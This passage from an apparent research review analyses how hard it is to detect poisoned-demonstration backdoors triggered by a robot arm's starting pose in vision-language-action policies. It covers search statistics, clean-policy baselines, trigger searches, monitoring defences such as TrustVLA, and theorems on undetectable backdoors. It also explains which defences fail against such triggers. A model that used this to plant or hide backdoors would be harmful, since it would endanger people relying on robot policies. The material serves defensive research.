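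The calculation also assumes independent trials, but robot trials often share a set-up or an operator. In an extreme case, suppose a tester runs 50 fixed starts ten times each and sees no failures. If the policy and simulator always behave the same way from a given start, 450 of the 500 trials are copies. If there is some randomness, the repeats improve the estimate of the failure rate at those 50 starts but add nothing about other starts. For other starts, the tester has a sample of at most 50, which gives a limit of 5.8%, and only if the 50 were drawn at random from the range of interest.

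*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* applies the same reasoning to objects. A claim about objects a policy has never seen should be judged by the number of different objects tested, not by how many times the robot handles each one. Counting positions the same way, each of the six LIBERO-Object tasks in which the target never moves has tested one target position.

### How many random starts would it take?

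A tester could deliberately vary the starting pose. Whether random poses would find a trigger depends mainly on how large the triggered region is compared with the range the tester explores. The following example is hypothetical.

If the tester picks each of the six joint angles uniformly and independently from its range, and the triggered region is a box covering a fraction f of each joint's range, a random start lands in the box with probability f⁶. The time column counts 30 seconds per trial, the length of Guo and colleagues' recordings, and excludes time spent resetting the scene.

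| Share of each joint's range | Chance per random start | Starts for a 95% chance of a hit | Time on one arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1 in 64 | about 190 | 1.6 hours |
| One third | 1 in 729 | about 2,200 | 18 hours |
| One quarter | 1 in 4,096 | about 12,300 | 4 days |
| One fifth | 1 in 15,625 | about 47,000 | 16 days |
| One tenth | 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | nearly 3 years |

The top row is feasible for a small laboratory. The bottom row would take more than three times as many episodes as Cui and colleagues ran in simulation across all nine of their policies. A regular grid of starting states with ten values per joint is certain to hit a box that spans a tenth of each joint's range, but the grid has a million points.

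The top row is also too optimistic for a hidden trigger. If each joint's range is centred on the usual pose, a box that spans half of every range always reaches that pose, so the backdoor would activate there and the policy would fail its ordinary tests. A box that covers an equal share of every range and avoids the usual pose has to be smaller, so 190 is a minimum for regions of this shape.

Trigger regions with other shapes could be easier to hit. A network trained on a shifted pose might rely on only some of the joints. If two joints mattered and the region covered a tenth of each one's range, about 300 random starts would be enough. The probabilities multiply, as they do for independent trigger nets in a circuit.

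The tester can't choose the size of the trigger region but can choose the range of starting poses to test. Suppose the region is 3 degrees wide in each joint. If the range extends 15 degrees either side of the usual pose, the region covers a tenth of each joint's range, and the tester needs about 3 million starts. If it extends only 7.5 degrees, the region covers a fifth, and about 47,000 starts are enough. Halving every joint's range reduces the number of starts by a factor of about 64, provided the trigger is still inside the smaller range.

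The attacker's preference for small shifts helps the tester, because a trigger close to the usual pose lies inside a narrow range, which random starts can cover far more densely than a wide one. The attacker could choose a larger shift, but a person would then notice the pose more easily. However, the tester doesn't know in advance how small the shift is, and random starts will always miss the trigger if their range is even slightly too narrow to include it.

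### Nobody has measured the region

No published study, including State Backdoor, appears to have measured the size of a triggered region in a robot policy's joint space. Without that measurement, there is no way to tell which row of the table is closest to Guo and colleagues' attack.

Their results suggest some limits on the region's size. The backdoor worked about nine times in ten on a low-cost arm, which is unlikely to return to exactly the same six angles each time, so the region is probably at least as wide as the arm's positioning error. It can't extend as far as the usual pose, because the poisoned policies performed almost normally from there. Between those limits, it could be a fraction of a degree wide or many degrees.

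Guo and colleagues' experiment on watermarking datasets comes closest to measuring how large a region of starting poses activates the backdoor. The trigger there serves as a hidden mark that shows whether somebody trained on the data. The researchers started the robot from a set of candidate poses, only one of which was the real trigger, and ranked the candidates by how closely the policy's behaviour matched the planted behaviour. The real trigger came first 97.3% of the time, so the policies did not respond equally strongly to all the poses. The region must be small if some of the other candidates were only a degree or two from the trigger, but it could be large enough for a few hundred random starts to find if they were spread across the arm's whole reach. The paper gives neither the number of candidates nor the distances between them.

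## Telling a triggered failure from an ordinary failure

If a tester starts the arm inside the triggered region, the robot drops a block or misses a drawer handle, but robots without a backdoor also make these mistakes. The tester has no golden design for comparison, and many policies choose their movements partly at random, so even two runs of the same policy differ. When Cui and colleagues corrupted the arm position reported to the policy π0.5 but left its images unchanged, the policy's first movement changed only about as much as it does between two runs with identical inputs.

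A robot tester therefore has to compare failure rates, which requires knowing how often a clean policy fails from the same pose.

### Clean policies and moved starts

The most useful evidence comes from LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark in which Fei, Wang and colleagues vary the LIBERO tasks in seven ways, including by changing the robot's starting state. Ma and colleagues took a policy that had succeeded in 96.75% of standard LIBERO episodes and, without further training, ran it once on each of the benchmark's 10,030 variants.

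| What changes | Variants | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 1,142 | 94.9% |
| Background | 1,076 | 94.1% |
| Sensor noise | 1,601 | 90.2% |
| Wording of the instruction | 1,537 | 83.9% |
| Layout of the objects | 1,525 | 79.1% |
| Camera viewpoint | 1,599 | 65.7% |
| Robot's starting state | 1,550 | 60.8% |

The policy succeeded least often from moved starts, in 942 of 1,550 episodes. Ma and colleagues caution that the seven kinds of change are not equally severe, so the order of the rows does not show what the policy is inherently worst at.

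This policy may not have received readings of its own state. The saved training script turns that input off, although Ma and colleagues say that knowing whether the setting took effect would require checking the code version. If it did, the policy could detect the new pose only through its cameras. An arm that starts in a new pose looks different and has to follow a different path to the object, and either change could make a clean policy fail.

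Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, found the same weakness in a very different system, a model that reasons in text before each move and learned by trial and error in simulation instead of copying demonstrations. It succeeded in 74.4% of standard LIBERO episodes. When the start was moved, its success rate fell by 36.5 points to about 38%, the largest of the seven drops.

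Some policies may cope better. *From Noise to Intent* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that a policy that predicts a coarse path and then refines it is strongly robust to changes in the robot. A standard LIBERO score is a poor way to identify such policies. *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists published averages for 13 other policies, all between 94.4% and 98.9%, even though the evaluation protocols differ. Ide and colleagues had already found that two policies with nearly equal scores can differ enormously once an object moves.

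The LIBERO-Plus results are only a rough guide to how a clean policy would behave from the trigger pose in State Backdoor. State Backdoor uses a small shift of unreported size, while LIBERO-Plus may include large ones because it is meant to test robustness. If LIBERO-Plus moves the arm further than the trigger does, a clean policy should fail less often from the trigger pose than in the LIBERO-Plus tests. LIBERO also simulates a Franka arm with seven joints, whereas the arm in State Backdoor has six.

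### The missing control

To judge how many of the failures from the trigger pose are caused by the poisoning, we need to test both a clean policy and a poisoned policy from the ordinary pose and from the trigger pose. Guo and colleagues report three of these four results, leaving out the clean policy's result from the trigger pose.

If a poisoned policy fails from that pose with probability t and a clean one with probability c, poisoning adds t − c to the failure rate. Suppose t is 90%, roughly the level Guo and colleagues report on the real arm. Poisoning then adds 80 percentage points if the clean policy fails 10% of the time. It adds 51 points if the clean policy fails 39% of the time, as Ma and colleagues' policy did from moved starts, and 28 points if it fails 62% of the time, as Tang and colleagues' result implies. The policy would have a backdoor in all three cases, but in the last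 one most of the failures would have happened without it.

The control takes little work compared with the rest of the study. A hundred trials of a clean policy would estimate a failure rate near 39% to within about ten percentage points, which is precise enough to separate these cases. Bühler and Schutera ran the equivalent control for their trigger word, and it reduced the apparent effect of one poisoned episode by about half.

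Comparison with a clean policy would not rule out every other explanation for the failure, because poisoned training might make a policy fragile from any unfamiliar pose. Ruling that out would require starting the poisoned policy from other poses just as far from the usual one. Guo and colleagues' experiment on watermarking datasets comes close to doing this.

### Picking the trigger from a list

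In the watermark experiment, Guo and colleagues ranked candidate poses by how closely the policy's response to each one matched the planted behaviour. The true pose came first 97.3% of the time on average, with a range of 96.7% to 98.0% across the five tasks.

How impressive this is depends on the number of candidates, which is not stated. There must have been more than ten, because the true pose ranked in the top ten in 99.7% of cases rather than all of them. With eleven candidates, guessing would rank the true pose first about 9% of the time.

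The paper's significance tests do not narrow the number down further. They give a stronger result for reaching the top ten than for coming first, although a guess is ten times as likely to reach the top ten. At the reported accuracies, a single test applied to the same trials should have given a stronger result for coming first.

Even with these gaps, the experiment is good evidence that the poisoned policies respond differently to the trigger than to most other candidates. It would be better evidence against general fragility if the paper reported how far the candidates were from the usual pose, because a policy might well behave normally at candidates close to that pose and still fail at many others as unusual as the trigger.

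The experiment also relies on knowledge that a tester would lack. Guo and colleagues knew what response to look for and that the true pose was on the list. Some pose will rank first even when the policy is clean, so a tester would also need to know how high a score must be to indicate a backdoor. Guo and colleagues say that a model trained without the marked data would show no such response, but they report results only for models trained with it.

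The outlier test in Syeda and Elmahallawy's re-run had the same kind of advantage, because the researchers supplied the triggered inputs themselves.

### False alarms from counting failures

A tester who knows neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour can still count failures. Suppose this tester runs ten trials from each pose and flags the pose if at least nine fail. For a pose with failure probability f, and independent trials, the chance of a flag is

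10f⁹(1 − f) + f¹⁰.

If a clean policy fails 39% of the time from moved starts, the rule has a 0.14% chance of flagging a given pose. If a trigger makes the policy fail 90% of the time, that chance is 74%. The rule separates triggered from ordinary failures well at any single pose, but it misses the trigger about a quarter of the time.

A search covers many poses, so some false alarms are likely even if each one is improbable. In 1,000 poses where a clean policy fails 39% of the time, the tester can expect one or two. If exactly one of the 1,000 poses is a trigger, a flagged pose is the trigger only about a third of the time. The search takes 10,000 trials of 30 seconds each, or about three and a half days on one arm.

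The number of false alarms depends heavily on the clean failure rate. With a 62% failure rate, a clean pose has a 6% chance of being flagged, or about 60 false alarms in 1,000 clean poses. With a 10% rate, the chance is about one in 110 million. Making a policy robust to moved starts would therefore also make a backdoor easier to recognise.

Ten more trials at each flagged pose would eliminate nearly all of these chance alarms. But the calculation assumes that every pose is equally hard for the clean policy. Real failures may cluster, with the policy failing almost every time from some poses and rarely from others. In the next table, the average failure rate stays at 39% and only the spread of failures across poses changes.

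| How a clean policy's failures are spread | Expected false alarms in 1,000 poses |
|---|---|
| Every pose fails 39% of the time | 1.4 |
| One pose in ten fails 90% of the time, and the others fail a third of the time | 74 |
| 39% of poses always fail, and the others never do | 390 |

Running more trials does not remove the alarms in the lower two rows, because the true failure rate at those poses is at least 90%. Failure rate alone does not distinguish a pose that is hard for a clean policy from a trigger.

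Ma and colleagues ran each LIBERO-Plus variant once, so their 608 failures from moved starts could be spread in any of these ways. However, their output files held duplicate results for 101 of the 10,030 variants, and only three of those pairs conflicted. If each run had succeeded independently at the overall rate of 80%, about 32 pairs would have conflicted. This suggests that success depends mostly on the variant, not on chance. The evidence is weak, because the duplicates may not be typical, and a rerun that reused the same random numbers would automatically match the original.

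Other results support this, including the task in which X-VLA went from always succeeding to always failing when Ide and colleagues moved the object. Cui and colleagues found that outcomes clustered strongly by task. Accounting for this clustering made the confidence interval for one average over 168,000 simulated episodes about twelve times as wide, so those episodes gave about as much information as 1,200 independent ones.

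One remedy is to run a second policy, trained on trusted data, from each flagged pose. If it succeeds, the task is at least possible from there. Cui and colleagues used a similar check in LIBERO-RIG, their benchmark of changes to a robot's hardware and set-up. They confirmed that either a controller that knew about the change or at least one of the policies could solve each changed condition.

But clean policies also fail in different places, so a difference between two policies does not prove that one has a backdoor. When Cui and colleagues twisted the main camera, π0.5 still succeeded in 86.7% of episodes on average and X-VLA in 32.9%, although both had scored about 97% with the camera in its normal position. A trusted policy with the same architecture and similar training would be a fairer comparison, but a buyer who downloads a finished model may be unable to train one.

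The two policies also have to run under the same conditions. Yang and colleagues tested a policy whose image-and-language component normally updates every 0.2 seconds. On one group of LIBERO tasks, it succeeded 97.5% of the time at that rate but only 61.4% when the component updated every two seconds. A slower computer could therefore cause about as many failures as moved starting positions did for Ma and colleagues' policy.

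### Moving the arm and changing its reported state

Starting the arm in a new pose changes the readings the policy receives, the view from the cameras and the path to the object. LIBERO-RIG isolates the effect of the readings. In one set of tests, Cui and colleagues added random noise to the hand position and orientation reported to the policy. The controller that moves the arm still used the true values, so the arm carried out every command correctly.

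The noise had almost no effect on most policies. At the middle of five noise levels, with typical errors of 10 millimetres and 2 degrees, eight policies had an average success rate of 93.1%, compared with 93.2% without noise. A test of one of them, OpenVLA-OFT, also added the same noise to the controller's own estimate of the arm's state, which made the arm move wrongly.

| Typical position error | Success with noise in the policy's readings | Success with noise in the controller's estimate |
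|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| 5 mm | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| 10 mm | 97.2% | 89.0% |
| 20 mm | 96.0% | 47.0% |

Cui and colleagues conclude that these policies probably locate the arm by sight. Random noise could average out over an episode, but a constant shift like a pose trigger would not. However, they also gave OpenVLA-OFT completely random and frozen readings on the same group of tasks, and report that its success stayed at the usual 97% with fully corrupted readings.

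The average hides differences between policies. Two of the eight, NORA and MolmoAct, never pass the readings to the network, so their perfect resistance to the noise is not evidence of robustness. X-VLA does depend on the readings, and its success rate fell from 97.6% to 77.7% at the harshest noise level, where typical errors were 50 millimetres and 8 degrees.

Moving the robot did far more harm. When Cui and colleagues shifted its base by 15 centimetres and turned it by 25 degrees, leaving the objects where they were, the average success rate fell to 33.1%. LIBERO-RIG does not vary the arm's starting joint positions, so it does not directly test a pose trigger. But together with the noise results, the result suggests that clean policies fail from moved starts mainly because of changes in what they see and how they have to move, and much less because of changes in their numerical state inputs.

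Most clean policies would be less likely to fail when only the reported state changes than when the arm is moved. X-VLA is a reason not to treat a failure after a change in reported state alone as proof of a backdoor, because a clean policy that relies on its state readings will also perform worse when they are wrong.

A poisoned policy could pass the LIBERO-RIG noise test as easily as a clean one, because training could teach it to respond to its readings near the trigger and ignore them everywhere else.

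Very small differences in these tests are also meaningless. The policy LingBot-VA, which Cui and colleagues ran only on the longer tasks, does not take state as input, yet it scored 2.2 points higher with the harshest noise than without it. They did not establish why, and they decline to interpret any difference of that size.

### How the robot fails

A success count throws away most of what happened in an episode, and the manner of a failure might reveal its cause. Bühler and Schutera's planted failure sent the arm to one fixed position, which looks quite unlike a fumbled grasp. Ordinary failures can be very mixed. When Tang and colleagues tried their LIBERO-trained model on a real two-armed robot, it failed 23 of 30 trials:

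- It ran out of moves in ten trials.
- It knocked the object over in four and reasoned for too long before a single move in another four.
- It stopped in an unsafe pose in two, did not fully lift the object in two, and picked up the wrong object in one.

Some of these failures have little to do with the robot's movements. In simulation, a third of the model's episodes on LIBERO's longer tasks ended because it reached the limit on how much text it can hold in one episode. A benchmark records such an episode as a failure even if every movement up to that point was sensible.

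Records of the arm's motion can at least help distinguish a bad policy from a bad controller. Ma and colleagues examined a failed episode in a different simulated benchmark, in which the hand stayed 20 to 30 centimetres from the object and the object barely moved. The measured joint angles were within about 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of the commanded ones, so the arm was moving as commanded and the problem was more likely in the commands. The records would not show whether somebody had planted this behaviour or the policy had learned badly.

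Repetition does not prove that a failure was planted. Before its robot training, Tang and colleagues' model failed all 30 of its trials on the real robot, 25 of them by running out of moves.

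## Directed searches for triggers and failures in learned policies

Sampling starting poses at random could take millions of trials to hit a small triggered region, so a practical search needs a signal to guide it. Circuit-testing methods have signals that register progress long before any trigger activates. MERO keeps a flipped bit if it brings one more rare net to its rare value, and DETERRENT rewards its agent for each compatible net it adds.

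A hypothetical example shows how much this partial credit helps. Suppose a triggered region covers a tenth of the range of each of six joints, and the tester tries ten values per joint. If the tester can observe only whether the arm fails, they may have to try all one million combinations. If the policy's behaviour instead became measurably worse each time another joint entered its triggering range, and there were no noise, the tester could adjust the joints one at a time and finish in 60 trials.

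No published study shows whether a VLA policy gives such feedback near a state trigger. The poisoned recordings train the network to fail from the trigger pose and the clean ones train it to work from the usual pose, but neither set determines how it behaves from poses in between. Neural network outputs often change gradually, so a partial response near the trigger is plausible, but a sharp boundary is also possible. State Backdoor compares the true pose with other candidates in its watermark experiment but does not report how the response changes with distance from the true pose.

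Counting rare values, as MERO does, would not be enough to find a trigger that is a small shift in a robot's starting pose. A circuit tester can list the nets with rare values without knowing the trigger. But a robot arm may pass through each joint angle of the shifted pose in ordinary work, so that only their combination at the start of a task is unusual.

### Training an opponent to find the trigger

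The best evidence that a directed search can find an unknown trigger comes from simulated contests between two agents. An attack called BackdooRL trains an agent to fail when its opponent makes a particular sequence of movements. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) aims to detect such agents without knowing the sequence.

The researchers train a new opponent by reinforcement learning and reward it whenever the suspect agent loses reward. The opponent acts for 10 steps against humanoid agents or 40 against four-legged "ants". It then does nothing for 50 steps while the researchers add up the suspect's rewards, because a triggered agent takes time to fail. A humanoid counts as triggered if it falls during this pause, and an ant counts as triggered if its total reward is abnormally low.

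Whether the backdoor activates can depend on the game's initial state, so the researchers repeat the search with different random seeds, each fixing a different one. They tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each type of agent and game. The search found a working trigger on at least 11.6% of 500 seeds for ant agents and at least 36.6% for humanoid agents. It never found one for a clean agent. One success is enough to flag an agent, so *PolicyCleanse* reports 100% accuracy when many seeds run in parallel.

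In a separate test, three seeds were enough to catch every backdoored agent. This is hard to reconcile with the lowest success rates, at which a 95% chance of detection would take about 25 independent seeds for ants and seven for humanoids. Those rates probably come from harder variants of the attack, in which the triggered agent moves at random or stands still instead of failing quickly.

The search often found movements that differed from the planted ones but had the same effect. This helps the tester, who can succeed by reaching any part of the triggering region. It also makes the result harder to interpret, because a wide region is easy to find even with poor guidance. In the sumo game, almost any noticeably unusual movement was likely to set off the backdoored agents. The experiments do not show how much of the search's success came from the reward signal and how much from the region's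 size.

Backdoors would be harder to find this way in a robot arm's policy. The opponent in these games receives a reward at every step, while a trial from a chosen starting pose usually returns a single success or failure. A fall is also a clear sign of a backdoor in the games, since a clean humanoid seldom falls while its opponent stands idle. Clean VLA policies often fail when the starting pose is changed, so a search that rewards failure would collect many poses unrelated to any backdoor.

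*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) also treats trigger recovery as an optimisation problem. The method needs a trained policy and a clean environment, but no knowledge of the attack or access to the original training. Someone who downloads a robot policy is in a similar position, but the method was developed for agents trained by reinforcement learning, not for policies that imitate demonstrations.

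### Learning which starting conditions cause failure

Uesato and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, searched over the initial conditions of a simulated car and a simulated humanoid, including the humanoid's joint configuration. This brings their work closer to the pose problem, although they were looking for ordinary catastrophic failures, not backdoors.

A well-trained agent may fail so rarely that random testing finds no failures. A search then has almost nothing to learn from, because nearly every episode returns the same result. Uesato and colleagues therefore collected failures from versions of the agent from earlier in training, which fail more often. They trained a second network on those failures to predict how likely a given initial condition is to cause one, then tested the final agent on the conditions with the highest predictions. This method found failures with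 198 times fewer episodes than random testing in one setting and 3,100 times fewer in the other.

Choosing hard conditions on purpose would normally exaggerate the failure rate. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each result. If a condition x has probability p(x) in ordinary use and the search picks it with probability q(x), the failure rate in ordinary use is

P(failure) = average over the chosen conditions of [p(x) ÷ q(x)] × F(x),

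where F(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. A failure in a condition that the search picks 100 times too often therefore counts as a hundredth of a failure. The correction works as long as the search gives some probability to every condition that can cause a failure in ordinary use.

For a planted trigger, the corrected failure rate could be misleading. If the arm never starts from the trigger pose in ordinary use, p(x) is zero there, so even a failure that always occurs from that pose adds nothing to the estimate. The tester would have to look at the list of failures the search found instead of the rate.

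The method also fails if the final agent breaks down under different conditions from the weaker agents, which is a serious risk with a backdoor. An earlier version of the same poisoned policy might already respond to the trigger, but the predictor could learn this only if some of that version's episodes started inside the triggered region. Somebody who downloads a finished policy usually has no earlier versions. A weaker clean policy could be used instead, but it has no backdoor, so its failures would steer the search towards poses that are hard for any policy.

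### Automated failure searches for VLA policies

Several groups have built tools that search for conditions in which robot policies fail. The most detailed recent example is *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Its method, Q-DEG, changes 25 numbers that describe a simulated LIBERO scene: the positions of the objects, the camera's position and angle, the light's position, and the colours of the table and of reflections. If a change would make the instruction false, for example by moving a bowl away from the plate it should be next to, the software makes the smallest correction that makes the instruction true again.

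Q-DEG runs the policy four times in each scene and records the failure rate. Four runs allow only five possible rates, so many scenes tie, and the failure rate alone gives the search little guidance. Q-DEG therefore also uses the network's internal activity at the start of each run. It reduces this activity to two numbers, which place the scene in a cell of a 100-by-100 grid. A scene scores higher if it causes many failures or if its cell is one where the search has found few failures so far. Q-DEG then generates new scenes from the high-scoring ones.

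Q-DEG can keep a scene because it puts the network in an unfamiliar state, which gives the search a kind of partial credit. A trigger pose might also put the network in an unfamiliar state. But Q-DEG doesn't vary the arm's starting pose, and its published tests don't include backdoored policies.

One of Q-DEG's rules would also work against a backdoor search. Q-DEG is meant to improve the policy by training it on its own successes in difficult scenes, so a scene in which all four runs fail gets a failure score of zero. If the same rule were applied to starting poses, a trigger pose that causes failure 90% of the time would fail all four runs 66% of the time, and its average score would be 0.24. A pose from which a clean policy fails 39% of the time would average 0.37, so the search would prefer this ordinary difficult pose to the trigger.

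*Predictive Red Teaming* (2025), from Google DeepMind and Princeton, predicts how much a policy's performance will drop under changed conditions, such as different lighting, without running the robot. It simulates the changes by editing camera images with a generative model, then estimates the drop using an anomaly detector fitted to the policy. Training on data collected under conditions where it predicted poor performance improved performance in those conditions by a factor of two to seven. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) deforms objects until the policy fails to handle them. It also describes RoboMD, an earlier system that uses reinforcement learning to change features of the scene, with a reward when the policy fails.

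| Search | What it changes | What guides it |
|---|---|---|
| Q-DEG, by Zhao and colleagues | Objects, camera, light and colours | Failure rate over four runs, and new internal activity |
| *Predictive Red Teaming* | Camera images | Predicted drop in performance |
| *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* | Shapes of objects | Failures of the policy under test |
| RoboMD | Features of the scene | A reward for each failure |

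None of the four varies the arm's starting joint positions. Image editing is especially unsuited to finding the State Backdoor trigger, because it leaves the joint readings unchanged.

### Policies that depend on the starting pose

Jung and Park (2026), in *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, fine-tuned VLA policies to make a simulated two-armed humanoid pick up an apple, then tested them from 17 starting poses. Success rates from the same pose varied widely between policies, and a single policy could do well from one pose and badly from another.

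One pose repeatedly made the robot favour its right hand even when the apple was on its left. From nearby poses that resembled the training data, its choice of hand matched the apple's position better. Jung and Park then took two poses that led to different behaviour and swapped only selected joint values between them. Swapping two joints of the right arm was enough to change which hand the robot preferred.

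They measured the preference from the robot's first movements instead of waiting for the task to end. If A_R and A_L are the average sizes of the movements that the policy commands on the right and left sides, the score is

H = (A_R − A_L) ÷ (A_R + A_L).

A score near 1 means almost all the movement is on the right, and a score near −1 means almost all of it is on the left. A score near zero can mean equal movement on both sides or very little movement at all.

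The training data probably explains much of the problem. An earlier dataset of 306 episodes used two starting poses, each paired with one apple position, so a network could learn to choose a hand from the pose alone. Jung and Park replaced it with 304 episodes in which each of eight poses appeared equally often with the apple on either side, and the policies became much more robust. Adding training poses around one pose with a low success rate raised its success from 30% to 75%.

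This behaviour resembles a state trigger, because a particular arm position makes the policy act inappropriately, but nobody planted it. A search for backdoors would also find accidents like this, which would be worth fixing, though a tester could easily mistake one for sabotage.

If a trigger depended on only two joints, as the preference in this experiment seems to, random starts would hit it far sooner than if it depended on all six. The score H also gives a graded measurement, while a success count gives only a pass or a fail. But Jung and Park knew they were looking for a preference between hands, and they tested a fixed list of poses. To follow the score, a search would need it to rise steadily as the arm approaches a bad pose, and their results do not show that it does.

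No public study appears to have searched a VLA policy for an initial-state trigger without knowing the trigger in advance. State Backdoor supplied its own trigger, as did Syeda and Elmahallawy's re-run of it. It is therefore unknown how often existing search methods would find such a trigger, or how many trials they would need.

### Blocking unusual inputs

Some defences try to make the trigger harmless without finding it. In *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022) consider a user who downloads a policy and lacks the resources to retrain it, but can run it for a while in an environment where no attacker can show it a trigger.

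The user records the states that the policy observes there and calculates the directions in which they vary. For D numbers per state, there are D such directions, and the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_D measure how much the states vary along each one. The user keeps the first d directions, which Bharti and colleagues call the safe subspace E, and removes the rest from every later observation. If s is the true state and f is the change that the trigger makes to it, the policy π then receives only the projection of s + f onto E. When f lies entirely outside E,

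π(Proj_E(s + f)) = π(Proj_E(s)),

so the policy acts as though there were no trigger.

Removing directions can also remove useful information. Bharti and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the total reward lost compared with an optimal policy is at most

L ÷ (1 − γ)² × √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε.

L limits how sharply the policy can react to a small change in its input, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. The last term, ε, shrinks as the user collects more clean states. The first term does not, but it is zero if the clean states never vary in the discarded directions.

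Otherwise the bound can be very loose. Rewards in the proof lie between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 the largest possible total is 100, while 1 ÷ (1 − γ)² is 10,000. The guarantee is then useful only if L times the square root is below 0.01.

Bharti and colleagues tested the defence on two Atari games. In Boxing, the policy read 32 bytes of the game's memory, and the trigger changed a byte that is always zero in normal play. In Breakout, the trigger was a 6-by-6-pixel square in the corner of the image. With enough clean samples, the defence restored the policy's normal performance in both games. The researchers tried up to 24 samples for Boxing and 36,864 for Breakout, where each state has 28,224 pixel values. The defence discarded information the policy needed if d, the number of directions it kept, was too small, and let the trigger through if d was too large.

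The guarantee depends on the trigger lying wholly in directions outside the safe subspace. This is a reasonable assumption for a trigger in an unused byte of memory, but not for a trigger pose. An arm doing ordinary work usually moves all its joints, so its clean readings vary in all six directions and the projection removes little. A trigger pose can be an unusual combination of joint angles without using any new direction. The defence might help if the trigger shifted a joint that never moves during the task, because the projection would remove that shift.

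The proof also assumes that the trigger changes only the policy's perception of the world. This assumption fails when a technician moves the arm, because that changes the world too. Even if the projection removed the shift from the readings, the arm would still start from the new pose, and the policy would have the wrong position.

*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) reuses this kind of guarantee for agents that control radio networks and reports full recovery in its main test with eight clean episodes. It keeps the assumption about the subspace, so it does not extend the guarantee to pose triggers.

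### Watching the policy while it runs

A defence that monitors a policy in use has an advantage over a search because it doesn't have to find the trigger; the attacker has to supply it. *PolicyGuard* (2026) and *BehaviorGuard* (2026) take this approach with reinforcement-learning agents. *TrustVLA* (July 2026) is the most fully tested example for VLA policies.

TrustVLA compares the network's internal activity with a record of clean episodes. If the activity looks abnormal, it searches the image for a small area responsible, at most 16 of the 256 patches the network divides the image into. It hides candidate areas one at a time and checks whether the activity returns to normal. If it finds such an area, it paints plausible background over that area and lets the robot continue. Otherwise, it enters a fail-safe mode.

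The researchers tested it on BadVLA and on INFUSE, a backdoor designed to survive later training on clean data. In the next table, attack success is the share of ordinary successes that are lost when the trigger is present, averaged over the four groups of LIBERO tasks.

| Attack | Attack success, undefended | Attack success with *TrustVLA* | Triggered episodes flagged | Clean episodes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
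| BadVLA | 100% | 7.0% | 1,989 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,000 |
| INFUSE | 100% | 2.2% | 2,000 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,000 |

TrustVLA also worked on a physical arm, although less completely. The trigger was a purple wooden block. Without the block, the backdoored policy succeeded in 17 of 30 trials on one task and 28 of 30 on another. With the block present, it succeeded once on each task. TrustVLA raised those counts to 15 and 24.

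These results are strong for the triggers the defence covers, which are visible and confined to a small area. The paper explicitly excludes non-visual triggers from its claims, and a trigger in the joint readings has no image patch to paint over. The first stage might still detect such a trigger, because it examines the network's activity rather than the image, but the researchers did not test this. At best, the robot would stop instead of recovering.

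The physical trials also began from the same home pose every time, so they did not measure how often the monitor would raise a false alarm if a clean policy started from a different pose. A defence against pose triggers would have to cope with different starting poses. The image-based defences and mild pruning tested in State Backdoor failed, and no published VLA defence has stopped an initial-state trigger.

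### Theorems on detecting backdoors

Theoretical work explains why no general test for backdoors should be expected. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious company training a classifier for a customer can insert a backdoor that no efficient tester can find by querying the classifier. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Even if such a tester could also query the clean original, it would have a negligible chance of finding an input on which the two classifiers disagree.

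The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which cryptographers widely believe. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that some backdoors stay hidden from a tester who can inspect the whole network. This second result applies to certain fairly simple ways of training a network and relies on more specialised assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard.

The attacker in these theorems controls training and designs the backdoor to be undetectable. In State Backdoor, the attacker only adds recordings to a dataset, and the victim trains the policy in the usual way. The theorems prove that undetectable backdoors exist but do not imply that ordinary training on poisoned demonstrations produces one.

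A pose trigger is probably detectable in this sense, because its triggered region must have some width to work on a real arm. It can still be impractical to find by trial. A search that needs 3 million random starts would count as efficient in theory, since a computer can easily make that many queries, but it would take years on one physical arm.

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who, like a monitor, must recognise a trigger when it arrives. In the paper's game, the trigger is drawn at random from the ordinary distribution of inputs. The attacker changes a function's output at that input, but may change it on at most a small fraction ε of all inputs. The defender then receives the function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

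If the defender has unlimited computing power, defence is possible exactly when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, so a class that can represent more complicated functions is harder to defend.

Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with realistic computing power can protect any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. Some classes can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently, and the paper gives small decision trees as a natural case where defence is easier than learning. It also proves that a defender with realistic computing power cannot protect the class of all circuits of moderate size, assuming that an attacker can scramble a program so that its code does not reveal how it works.

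Their positive results depend on the trigger being chosen at random, so that the attacker can't pick an input that suits the attack. State Backdoor used an automated search to choose its trigger pose, which lay outside the starting poses that ordinary tests use. Large neural networks also have an enormous VC dimension, so even the result for unlimited computing power would cover only backdoors that affect an extremely small share of inputs.

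The impossibility result does not apply to poisoned demonstrations either. It assumes an attacker who can supply a deliberately scrambled function, but an attacker who poisons demonstrations gets whatever network the victim's training produces. That network might be easy or very hard to check, and finding out would take experiments on poisoned policies.
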